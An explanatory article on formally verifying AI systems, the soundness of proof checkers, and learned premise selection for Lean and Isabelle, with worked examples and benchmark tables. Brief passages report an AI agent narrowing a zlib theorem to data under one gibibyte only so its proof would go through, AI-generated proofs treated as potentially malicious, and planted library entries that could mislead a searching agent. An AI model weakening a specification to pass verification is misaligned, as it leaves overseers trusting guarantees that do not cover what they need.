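# Reliability of learned heuristics when formally verifying AI systems

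## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe, and where do learned guesses come in?

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have applied it to chip designs, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, and several groups of researchers now propose to apply it to AI systems. Unlike a test, a proof also covers the inputs nobody tried. But proofs are hard to find, and trained models now do much of the searching by guessing which known facts will help, which new facts might be true and which step to try next. Many of these guesses are wrong, and a very small program can show when that matters and when it does not.

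### A program, its specification and its proof

The example comes from Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture that Cameron Freer gave at MIT. It is a toy version of the software that grants or refuses access to files and services. The program takes a list of verdicts, each "allow" or "deny", and combines them into one answer. In the language Lean, with the names changed, it looks like this:

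```
def combine : List Verdict → Verdict
  | []            => deny
  | deny :: _     => deny
  | allow :: rest => combine rest
```

The program returns deny if the list is empty or starts with a deny. If the list starts with an allow, the program drops that item and checks the rest.

A specification is the formal statement of what a system must do. Here the requirement is that a single deny, anywhere in the list, outweighs every allow. Written formally, for any two lists `front` and `back`, putting a deny between them gives the answer deny:

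```
theorem one_deny_suffices (front back : List Verdict) :
    combine (front ++ deny :: back) = deny := by
  induction front with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons v vs ih => cases v <;> simp [combine, ih]
```

The last three lines prove the claim by induction on the length of `front`. If `front` is empty, the whole list begins with a deny and the program answers deny at once. Otherwise `front` begins with some verdict `v`, followed by a shorter list `vs` for which we may assume the claim holds (this assumption is `ih`). If `v` is a deny, we are done. If it is an allow, the program moves on to the rest of the list, where the assumption applies. The proof covers lists of every length, whereas testing all 2,097,151 lists of up to twenty verdicts would guarantee nothing about lists of twenty-one.

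Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, which are software for writing statements and proofs and checking them mechanically. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes how a proof is written. The user, human or AI, starts with the theorem as a goal and enters a command called a tactic, such as `induction`, `cases` or `simp`, which replaces the goal with others that are hopefully simpler. The user continues until no goals remain. The tactics assemble a complete proof object, which is checked step by step by the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code.

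A lemma is a statement proved as a step toward proving something else. A premise is a definition or an already proved lemma that a new proof may use. The `simp` step above uses two premises, the definition of `combine` and a library lemma about joining lists, which is not named in the step.

Amazon Web Services uses the same kind of proof in practice. Its authorisation language, Cedar, has a 1,700-line model in Lean with 5,700 lines of proofs, and work on the model exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The theorems are about the model, but customers run a separate 15,700 lines of Rust. The evidence that the two agree comes from 100 million comparison tests a night.

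### World model, safety specification, verifier

The requirement on `combine` relates an input to an output, so the outside world never enters into it. "This system never takes an action that leads to someone being harmed" is a different sort of requirement, because it relates an output to its consequences, and nobody can prove anything about consequences without a mathematical description of what causes what. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

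- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The specification should express society's tolerance for risk, ideally decided by collective deliberation. The guarantee may be a proof covering all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues. The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system, and the proof may concern only the system's outputs, such as a piece of code or a proposed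 action.

The phrase "relative to the world model" seriously limits the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof concise enough for people to read and check. In their view, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 9 doesn't require a readable proof, and they consider it sufficient for formal proofs. People need to understand the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long, but they don't need to read the proof itself. Accepting this for a proof of safety is bold, particularly if an AI system found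 the proof.

### Where the guesses enter

Learned models contribute to this work by choosing premises, conjecturing lemmas, choosing proof steps, and writing the specification or the world model. A model that does any of the first three is usually called learned guidance because it steers the search for a proof.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, and a given proof needs only a handful of them. Premise selection means picking out the few that are likely to help. AI agents that work in Lean have search tools for this, and the expert-level prover that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch starts from a neural retrieval system that searches the mathematical and computer science literature.

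Sometimes a proof needs a fact that is in no library. Take the textbook claim that reversing a list twice gives back the original. The usual proof by induction can't be finished without a lemma about joined lists, which says that the reversal of `xs ++ ys` is the reversal of `ys` followed by the reversal of `xs`. An equally natural guess keeps the two parts in their old order, but it is false. For the lists [1] and [2], it gives [1, 2], while the correct reversal is [2, 1]. Lemma conjecturing means proposing new intermediate statements of this kind, which may turn out to be false. In software, the conjectures are often invariants, properties that stay true at every step of a program's run. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that for simpler distributed protocols, the coding agent Claude Code can infer most of the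 invariants a proof requires within minutes.

Proving a theorem also requires choosing the next step. The proof about `combine` works by induction on `front`. Induction on `back` looks just as reasonable but makes no progress, because the program reads its list from the other end. Many steps are case splits. Subramanian's notes include a proof that encrypting a one-bit message twice with the same key restores it. The proof splits on the message and the key, and each of the four resulting cases is a trivial calculation. The notes also describe a proof about a convex polyhedron that splits into about 18.7 million cases, each a region of a five-dimensional space. Neural network verifiers also split their problems into cases, and a model can learn to predict which case to split next.

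Writing the specification or the world model is a different kind of task because it determines what has to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when the environment is too complex to describe by hand, language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, or a neural network could learn it from data. They also expect AI to propose and criticise specifications, and they discuss specifications that use neural components to represent hard-to-define concepts such as harm. Yang and colleagues discuss autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary-language mathematics into a formal language.

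An AI system searching for a proof can also influence what the theorem says. De Moura describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had an AI agent translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem holds only for data smaller than one gibibyte. The agent chose that limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not for any reason related to compression.

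### Why a bad guess cannot make a false statement pass

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, hold that people can validate a safety proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned with human interests. The reasoning behind this is short:

1. A checker takes a statement *s* and a candidate proof *p*, and it accepts or rejects. Where *p* came from makes no difference to the result.
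2. The checker is sound: for every *s* and every *p*, if it accepts *p* as a proof of *s*, then *s* is true.
3. Guidance affects only which candidates reach the checker.
4. So if the checker accepts, *s* is true, whatever guidance produced *p*.

Because step 2 covers "every *p*", soundness doesn't depend on a proof being typical or resembling those in some training set. It holds even if the candidate was typed at random, produced by a badly trained model, or written by an adversary who has studied the checker's source code. ("True" here means that the statement follows from the system's axioms and definitions.) We can therefore rely on an accepted proof without trusting the search that found it, as long as we can trust the check.

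This division of labour is older than language models. *ProofSketcher* (2026) recounts that designers of early proof assistants let only the kernel construct an object of the type "theorem", and that later tools that called on outside provers rebuilt or checked the results inside the assistant. AI work now uses the same arrangement. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which uses heuristic search to settle questions in algebra, treats all of its search code as untrusted. The heuristics may miss an answer or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

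An example from propositional logic makes the point concrete. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, considers four clauses about two unknowns:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four clauses. A solver that finds this can output a two-line certificate, with a hint for each line. Line 5 is the new clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Line 6 is the contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker follows the hints and confirms that they lead to a contradiction, so it doesn't need to search.

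If the first hint is corrupted to "1, 3", the checker sets x to false, clause 1 forces y, and clause 3 is satisfied. The checker finds no contradiction, so it rejects the certificate. We lose a proof of something true, but the bad hint doesn't prove anything false.

Learned guidance affects which true statements get proved and how much computation the search takes. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, whereas checking a candidate is quick. The proof system Metamath, for example, has a 300-line Python checker whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. If a proof takes ten steps and each step offers a hundred possible moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences, too many to try. A model that narrows each choice to three leaves 59,049, which a computer can try quickly. But if the model's three moves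 at step four leave out the one the proof needs, all 59,049 attempts fail, even though the theorem is true.

A timeout therefore doesn't show that a requirement is false. A second requirement for `combine` is that a list of one or more allows, with no deny, should give the answer allow. A prover would run until its time limit on this requirement, just as it might on a theorem that is true but difficult. A counterexample does show that the requirement is false: given a single allow, `combine` drops it, reaches the empty list and answers deny. In fact, `combine` answers deny for every list.

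Philipp builds the same caution into a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. If its checkers accept a certificate, the property holds, given a published list of assumptions, but a verdict of "not certified" doesn't show whether the property holds.

The standard terms for this asymmetry are soundness and completeness. A system is sound if it never accepts a false statement as proved. It is complete, for a stated class of statements, if it can prove every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The argument above depends only on soundness, so designers often give up some completeness to protect it. Philipp's checkers may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage but not soundness.

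Completeness can fail even with a perfect checker. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths without a proof. More often a proof exists but nobody finds it, which Subramanian's notes stress is a separate matter. A program that tried every string of symbols in order of length would eventually reach any existing proof, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the universe. Guidance shortens the search for some theorems, but if it permanently discards candidates, it can make proofs of others impossible to find. If only certified AI systems were allowed to run, poor guidance would keep safe systems off the market but would not let a dangerous one through.

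### What the argument takes for granted

That last claim holds only if the checker is sound, the statement is the right one, and somebody actually checks a certificate.

Real checkers are programs and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls very few bugs affecting soundness in Lean's kernel over many years, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. He responded by creating a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness.

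A program can satisfy a proved statement in a way nobody wanted. The toy program refuses everybody, even though the theorem about `combine` is true and its proof is valid. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is right only about the step from statement to proof. The argument therefore doesn't protect against errors by a learned model that writes specifications or world models, because its mistakes end up in the statement *s* and the checker examines only the proof *p*.

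The need for a certificate is easy to overlook because many respected verification tools don't produce one. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates each program and its specification into logical queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A solver can support a "satisfiable" result with a solution, but without a certificate it provides nothing to check for an "unsatisfiable" one. Philipp found that several solvers, including z3, sometimes return "unsatisfiable" wrongly. He extended z3 to write certificates, and his checkers then certified all 3,726 queries from a set of 20 Rust packages. Without the certificates, one also has to trust the solver's search heuristics, and step 3 of the argument no longer holds.

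Even when a proof exists as a file, someone has to check it in a way the file cannot interfere with. A Lean source file can execute arbitrary code while Lean processes it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For the riskiest cases, it recommends writing the theorem statement oneself in a trusted file, building the submitted proof in a sandbox, and checking an exported copy outside the sandbox.

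The procedure had its largest public trial in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), because experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel checked the entire export in under half an hour. These checks did not require anyone to read the 17 million lines or know how the AI had found the proof.

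The four tests come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. It appeared eight days before Alpöge's release and was prompted by a batch of 722 mathematics papers from OpenAI, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. For many of those, nobody had yet run the tests systematically when the post appeared.

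## How does a system pick the known lemmas a proof will need?

Premise selection cuts a library of several hundred thousand facts down to a short list before the proof search begins. The earliest selectors counted symbols, later ones learned from old proofs, and some recent ones have a language model plan the proof first and then look for the facts the plan requires. Any of them can leave out a fact the proof needs.

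### Why not use the whole library?

Automatic theorem provers combine facts to derive new ones, so each extra fact gives them more combinations to try. Meng and Paulson (2007) describe this problem in *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, having encountered it when they connected Isabelle to the provers E, SPASS and Vampire. Their 285 test problems typically came with between 1,300 and 2,500 facts attached, and the provers seldom solved more than 60 per cent of the problems within 50 seconds. Even fifty unnecessary facts made a difference, although Meng and Paulson had assumed they would not, because the provers generate hundreds of thousands of facts themselves. When they kept only facts that had already appeared in some successful proof, the success rate rose to about 80 per cent.

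In one test, the theorem prover Vampire did best when a filter cut the average problem from 909 facts to 142. That reduces the number of possible pairs of facts from about 413,000 to about 10,000. These counts cover only the first round, since every derived fact joins the pool.

For language models, the problem is instead that the library doesn't fit into their input. Without a selector, a model has to remember from its training which lemma goes with which kind of goal. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) point out in *LeanDojo* that relying on memory doesn't work for theorems that depend on lemmas the model never saw in training.

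### From a goal to a rebuilt proof

A hammer is a tool that selects premises, calls automatic provers and rebuilds their proof inside the proof assistant, all in response to one command. Isabelle's Sledgehammer was the first. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, built one for Lean, called LeanHammer, with a selector called LeanPremise. They follow one theorem from Mathlib through the whole process. It states that y is associated with the greatest common divisor of x and y if and only if y divides x. ("Associated" means equal up to a factor such as −1.)

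1. Lean sends the goal to LeanPremise, which returns a ranked list of 32 premises.
2. Aesop, a search tool inside Lean, splits the "if and only if" into two goals, one for each direction.
3. For the first goal, a program called Lean-auto translates the goal and the top 16 premises into a simpler logic and calls Zipperposition, an external prover. Zipperposition finds a proof and reports which premises it used. There are only two: the greatest common divisor of x and y divides x, and associated elements divide the same things.
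4. Duper, a weaker prover that can write Lean proofs, receives just these two premises and finds a proof of its own, which the kernel can check.

LeanHammer takes only the names of some premises from Lean-auto and Zipperposition, so a bug in either cannot make it unsound. According to Zhu and colleagues, Duper rarely fails after Zipperposition succeeds.

The other direction is harder, because Zipperposition can't prove it from the top 16 premises. But Aesop can apply any of the 32 premises directly, including premise 18, which states that two elements that divide each other are associated. Applying it leaves two small goals. Zipperposition and Duper prove one, and premise 4 is exactly the other. If LeanPremise had ranked premise 18 outside the top 32, LeanHammer could not have found this proof.

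*Magnushammer*, a hammer for Isabelle, skips the external provers and passes its selected premises straight to Isabelle's own proof tactics.

### Counting shared symbols

The filter that Meng and Paulson developed now goes by the name MePo, and Sledgehammer has used it widely. It involves no learning. The basic version works as follows:

1. Mark every symbol in the goal as relevant.
2. Give each fact in the library the score m/n, where n is the number of different symbols in the fact and m is how many of them are relevant so far.
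3. Accept the facts that reach the pass mark p, and mark all their symbols as relevant too.
4. Raise the pass mark to p + (1 − p)/c and go back to step 2. Stop when a round accepts nothing.

The best settings in the original tests were p = 0.6 and c = 2.4, so the pass mark rises from 0.6 to 0.77 and then to 0.86. Facts several steps removed from the goal therefore need a closer match.

Suppose the library now contains `reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs`, the lemma needed to prove the earlier claim about reversing a list twice. If we ignore the equals sign, the goal has one symbol, `reverse`. The lemma has two, `reverse` and `++`, so it scores 1/2 and MePo discards it.

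A refinement gives more weight to rare symbols. A relevant symbol that occurs n times in the problem counts as 1 + 2/log(n + 1) instead of 1. If `reverse` occurs 20 times, it counts as 1.66 (with natural logarithms), so the lemma scores 1.66/(1.66 + 1) = 0.62 and is selected. If `reverse` occurs 10,000 times, the lemma scores only 0.55 and is not selected. Once the lemma is selected, `++` also becomes relevant, and in the next round the score of facts about joining lists rises from 0 to 1.

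The number of selected facts can grow too quickly, because some symbols appear in so many theorems that each round brings in more facts than the last. Meng and Paulson therefore capped the number of facts per round. The best cap was 40 for SPASS, 60 for Vampire and 100 for E.

In their first set of tests, they reported that about 8 per cent of the filtered problems had lost a fact that seemed essential. The filter often rejected one basic theorem, that A is a subset of B if every element of A is in B, so they put it on a list of facts to include every time. In almost every test, filtering still raised the number of proofs found. But they noted that with enough computing time, the unfiltered problems should yield more proofs than the filtered ones, since filtering gives up completeness.

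### Learning from earlier proofs

MePo selects facts based only on what their statements look like. MaSh, a selector that joined MePo in Sledgehammer, learns from the thousands of finished proofs in a library, which show what facts people used. *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL* describes MaSh's two algorithms, k nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. Both start by turning every statement into a list of features, such as the symbols it contains.

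The nearest-neighbour method finds theorems that resemble the goal and recommends the premises used in their proofs. The version tested in *Machine Learning of Coq Proof Guidance* (2014) finds the k proved facts closest to the goal, gives each a weight based on its distance, and adds that weight to the score of every premise in its proof. In *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4* (2015), each neighbour also counts as one of its own premises.

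Suppose the three nearest theorems have weights 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The proofs of the nearest and the farthest used a lemma L, and the proof of the middle one used a lemma M. Then L scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, the nearest theorem itself scores 0.9, and M scores 0.7. L ranks first even if it shares no symbols with the goal, whereas MePo's first round could never rank such a lemma first. A lemma that no proof has used yet gets a score only if it is itself a neighbour.

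Naive Bayes estimates how likely a fact is to be useful, given the features of the goal. Leaving out refinements, the score is

```
score(f) = P(f) × P(feature 1 | f) × P(feature 2 | f) × ...
```

where P(f) is the share of past proofs that used the fact f, and P(feature | f) is the share of those proofs whose theorem had the feature. Say the goal mentions `reverse` and `map`. One lemma appears in 5 per cent of all proofs, and of the theorems it helped to prove, 80 per cent mention `reverse` and 40 per cent mention `map`. Its score is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.016. Another lemma appears in 20 per cent of all proofs, but only 10 per cent of those theorems mention `reverse` and 10 per cent mention `map`, so it scores 0.002. The method is "naive" because multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent, which symbols in mathematics rarely are.

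Both methods have had many small improvements. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), which works with the library of the proof assistant Mizar, lists some for nearest neighbours: rare features count for more, proofs with many premises count for less, and k no longer has to be fixed in advance. The program also has a chronological mode, in which it ignores any proof that uses facts introduced after the current goal.

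### Comparing vectors

Counting symbols treats `reverse` and `map` as unrelated marks. A neural network can learn that two statements are about similar things even when they use different words. Newer selectors use a network called an encoder, which reads a statement as text and turns it into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The selector compares the vector of the goal s with the vector of each premise p by cosine similarity:

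```
sim(s, p) = E(s) · E(p) / (‖E(s)‖ ‖E(p)‖)
```

E(s) and E(p) are the vectors for the goal s and the premise p. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The selector returns the k premises with the highest similarity to the goal. This design is usually called two-encoder retrieval because it encodes the goal and the premise separately, although ReProver (the prover from *LeanDojo*) and LeanPremise use the same network for both.

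This example uses two numbers per vector instead of hundreds. The goal is (0.6, 0.8), and the library has four premises. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For premise A, which is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity to the goal is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

| Premise | Vector | Similarity to the goal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
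| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 2 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 4 |

With k = 2, the selector returns A and C and drops B. If the proof needs B, the prover will fail however long it runs, and its output won't show that the selector caused the failure. Setting k = 3 would have avoided this, but a larger k also brings in more irrelevant facts. Zhu and colleagues chose their values of 16 and 32 by testing different ones on a held-out set of theorems, and found that too many premises made LeanHammer perform worse.

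The main advantage of this design is speed. The selector can compute the vectors of all library premises in advance, so a new goal needs only one pass through the network. LeanPremise usually takes about a second on a server without a graphics processor. The server computes vectors on demand for lemmas the user has just written, so they can appear in the results even though they weren't in the training data.

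A selector should also consider only accessible premises, which are those defined earlier in the same file or imported from other files. Lean would reject a proof that used any other premise. In the data for ReProver, this restriction cuts the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160.

### How the encoder learns

The encoder's training data consists of goals from human-written proofs, paired with the premises those proofs used. For each goal, training should move the vector of a premise that the proof used (a positive) closer to the goal and push the vectors of other premises (negatives) away. The standard way to do this is a contrastive loss, a number that is small when the positive scores well above the negatives. LeanPremise and *Magnushammer* use a form called InfoNCE. For one goal s with positive p⁺ and a set N of negatives, it is

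```
loss = −log [ exp(sim(s, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(s, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(s, p⁻)/τ) ) ]
```

where the sum runs over all p⁻ in N. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and LeanPremise sets it to 0.05.

If the human proof in the example above used B, the fraction in the brackets is about 0.0007, because A and C both score higher than B, and the loss is 7.24. If the proof used A instead, the loss is 0.04. Training adjusts the encoder's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss. If the proof used B, this would turn the vectors of the goal and B toward each other and push the vectors of A and C away from the goal's.

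ReProver uses a simpler loss, which sums the squared differences between each premise's similarity and its target, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. With B as the positive, the four errors are 0.4, 0.96, 0.8 and 0.28, and their squares add up to 1.8. This loss penalises D for its similarity of 0.28, even though D already ranks last. InfoNCE nearly ignores D and concentrates on A, the highest-ranked negative. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why LeanPremise does better than ReProver.

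When Yang, Swope and their colleagues trained ReProver with randomly drawn negatives, it often retrieved the wrong premise from the right file. A random negative is usually about another branch of mathematics, so the encoder can learn to reject it without learning to tell similar lemmas apart. The team therefore took some of the negatives from the same file as the positive.

LeanPremise has the opposite problem, since a premise treated as a negative may be one the goal needs. Each training step uses 256 goals, each with one positive and three sampled negatives, and compares every goal in the batch with all 1,024 premises. Popular lemmas appear in many proofs, so another goal may also need the positive for one goal. LeanPremise leaves such premises out of the other goal's negatives.

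That correction covers only premises used in the human proof. Many theorems have several proofs, and a lemma that would have given a shorter one still counts as a negative if the human proof left it out. So the encoder learns which lemmas people tend to use, and these don't fully match the lemmas that would work.

The two systems also differ in which premises they count as needed for a goal. ReProver learns to find the premises for the next tactic, because a language model then writes that tactic from the goal and the retrieved premises. LeanPremise learns to find the premises for the theorem's whole proof, including those that tactics such as `simp` use without naming them, because a hammer has to complete the proof. It also excludes 479 basic facts of logic that are nearly always relevant but never useful to the hammer.

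Two-encoder retrieval has a weakness in that it encodes each premise without using the goal. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting Mathematical Formalization with A Learning-based Premise Retriever*, address this in two ways. They compute separate vectors for a premise's hypotheses and its conclusion, then average the two, since a lemma may be useful because the goal's assumptions satisfy its hypotheses or because its conclusion matches the goal. They also add a reranker, a second network that takes the goal and one premise together and estimates how relevant the premise is. The reranker is too slow to run on a whole library, so it only reorders the top results. LeanPremise has no reranker. A hammer can tolerate a few irrelevant premises, and whether the right one ranks third or tenth makes little difference.

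### Following references through the library

Each entry in a library refers to others, but text encoders mostly ignore these links. *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski, 2025) turns Mathlib into a graph whose nodes are 180,907 premises and 259,580 goals. The graph links two nodes when a premise appears in the statement of another premise or in a goal.

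The method starts with the vectors from ReProver's encoder. A graph neural network then updates each premise's vector by mixing it with the vectors of the premises it refers to, using separate learned weights for references in the hypotheses and in the conclusion. It does this twice, so a premise's final vector also reflects premises two links away. A new goal joins the graph as a temporary node and gets its vector in the same way. The method again ranks premises by their cosine similarity to the goal.

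The new selector retrieved clearly more of the right premises than ReProver. But when the researchers removed parts of the graph, the results stayed about the same or improved slightly. They had also replaced ReProver's squared-error loss with InfoNCE and used every other premise in the library as a negative, and they concede that these changes may explain the improvement over ReProver. This fits what Zhu and colleagues suspected about the loss, although neither group tested it separately.

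In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the links without training a network on them. Their program first finds entries whose text matches the query. It then ranks entries by how often it would visit them if it followed references at random from those matches, returning to the matches every so often. This is a version of PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. A reranker then compares the top-ranked entries with the query again. The program can therefore find a lemma that has little in common with the query but supports several entries that match it.

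### Planning the proof before searching

All these methods start from the goal, but sometimes the facts needed to prove it are not apparent from its wording. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored over the integers when p is prime. The textbook proof substitutes a new variable and applies Eisenstein's criterion. A shorter proof in Mathlib needs three lemmas. One gives the algebraic identity behind the fraction, another identifies the fraction as a "cyclotomic polynomial", and the third states that cyclotomic polynomials cannot be factored. These lemmas are in different parts of the library, and the word "cyclotomic" does not appear in the problem.

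LeanSearch v2 has language models work out a strategy and then search for the facts it requires:

1. **Sketch.** A model writes an outline of a proof in ordinary language, with a search query for each step. It doesn't have to name any lemmas.
2. **Retrieve.** A search engine looks up each query in a version of Mathlib where every entry has a description in plain English. It uses an encoder and a reranker, neither of which has had any special training on Mathlib. Another model then discards the results that don't help with the step, even if that leaves none.
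3. **Reflect.** A model decides whether the library can support the outline as a whole. If not, it explains which steps failed and why, and the cycle starts again with a revised sketch, up to three times.

An empty result is useful because it signals that the model should try a different proof. Ranking methods that always return the top k premises cannot give this signal, even when the library contains nothing suitable. But the result depends on several judgements by language models, any of which may be wrong. The model may discard a useful lemma or give up on a strategy that would have worked.

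### Agents that search for themselves

A general-purpose AI agent can take over much of the work of finding lemmas, because it can read Lean's error messages and search again. Xu and colleagues tested this with the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, the model can write five search queries based on the problem, its failed attempt and the error message. Each query returns up to 50 library entries, which the model sees when it revises the proof.

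Here the model decides what to look for, but it still relies on a dedicated search tool to rank the library. The tool takes queries in ordinary language, unlike ReProver's retriever or LeanPremise, which take a formal goal. The search made a large difference: within 32 revisions, the model solved 47 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems without it and 71 with it. (It also means that text from the library goes straight into the model's input, where a planted entry might mislead it.)

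Agents can also partly do without a good selector. Gao and colleagues note that strong agents make up for weak search results by rewording their queries, or skip the search and prove the lemma they need themselves. Neither group surveyed the agents now in use, so it's unclear how many still call a selector trained for the task. A missing premise often makes a hammer's proof fail, whereas an agent may lose only time if the lemma is easy enough to prove again.

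## What do premise selection benchmarks measure, and how well do systems score?

Most benchmarks measure how many of the premises in a human-written proof a selector finds. On recent tests, the best systems find roughly half to three-quarters of them, and they find the complete set less often. A few experiments address the harder question of whether a prover still needs good premise selection by keeping the prover the same and changing only the search tool. In those experiments, strong general-purpose models solve many more graduate-level algebra problems when they can search the library, but the gain on olympiad problems is smaller.

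### Four ways to keep score

Let N be the set of premises that the recorded proof of a goal uses, and let T be the selector's top k suggestions. The usual measures are:

```
recall at k        = (number of premises in both N and T) / (number in N)
reciprocal rank    = 1 / (rank of the first suggestion that belongs to N)
full-set recovery  = 1 if T contains all of N, and 0 otherwise
proof rate         = (theorems proved) / (theorems attempted)
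```

Benchmarks average the first three measures over all goals, and the average reciprocal rank is called mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A theorem counts as proved if the proof assistant accepts a proof within a fixed limit on time or attempts.

Suppose a proof needs three premises and the selector ranks them 1st, 4th and 30th. Recall at 10 is 2/3, and full-set recovery at 10 is 0. With a cutoff of 32, both rise to 1. The reciprocal rank is 1 at either cutoff because it depends only on the rank of the first needed premise.

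A selector with high recall can still return incomplete sets of premises for many theorems. If every proof needs six premises and the selector finds each one independently with probability 0.9, it finds all six for 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of theorems. Real misses are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. At 90 per cent recall, the selector misses an average of 0.6 premises per theorem. If it never misses more than one per theorem, it finds the full set for only 40 per cent of theorems. If it misses all six for some theorems and none for the rest, it finds the full set for 90 per cent.

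The proof rate can differ from all of these. A prover may not need every premise on the list, or may find a different proof. It may also fail even when given the complete list.

### LeanDojo and the trouble with random test sets

The LeanDojo benchmark of 2023 contains 98,734 theorems from Mathlib, with 2,000 set aside for testing. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the test theorems at random makes provers look better than they are, because Mathlib often has blocks of similar theorems. For example, its file on quaternions, a number system that extends the complex numbers, has two neighbouring lemmas that simplify the conjugate of a product in which one factor is itself a conjugate. That factor comes first in one lemma and second in the other. Their proofs are identical, so a model that saw one in training can prove the other from memory.

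The benchmark therefore has a second data split, called novel premises, in which the test theorems rely on premises that no training proof uses.

ReProver proved 51.2 per cent of the test theorems, against 47.6 per cent for a version without retrieval. A graph-based selector from Petrovčič and colleagues has since outperformed ReProver's retriever on the random split, raising recall at 10 from 39.6 to 50.0 per cent and MRR from 0.33 to 0.41. They left the novel-premises split for future work, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain when memorisation no longer helps.

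### More premises, but not as many more proofs

Zhu and colleagues measured both recall and proof rate on 500 Mathlib theorems held out of the training data. LeanHammer has four settings, which differ in whether Aesop applies the premises directly, sends them to Zipperposition, or both. The last column counts a theorem if any of the four settings proved it. All figures are percentages.

| Source of premises | Recall at 32 | Proof rate, default setting | Proof rate, any setting |
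|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| ReProver | 38.7 | 12.0 | 22.3 |
| MePo | 42.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| LeanPremise | 72.7 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| The human proof | 100 | 41.0 | 43.0 |

The main claim for LeanPremise is that LeanHammer solves 21 per cent more goals with it than with earlier selectors. The success rate rose from 27.5 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of about 30 theorems. The gain in recall over MePo was much larger, at 73 per cent.

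One reason for the mismatch is that a selector can affect only some of the theorems. LeanHammer proves 16.9 per cent with no premises at all, and 57 per cent remain unproved even with every premise from the human proof. Some of those need induction or arithmetic, which its provers don't support, and others use features of Lean that Lean-auto can't translate. That leaves a range of about 26 percentage points. MePo covers 41 per cent of this range and LeanPremise 63 per cent. (The top of the range is not a strict limit, since a premise the human author left out might suit the hammer better.)

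The two selectors also help with different theorems, even though LeanPremise has much higher recall. Together they prove 37.6 per cent, more than either does alone.

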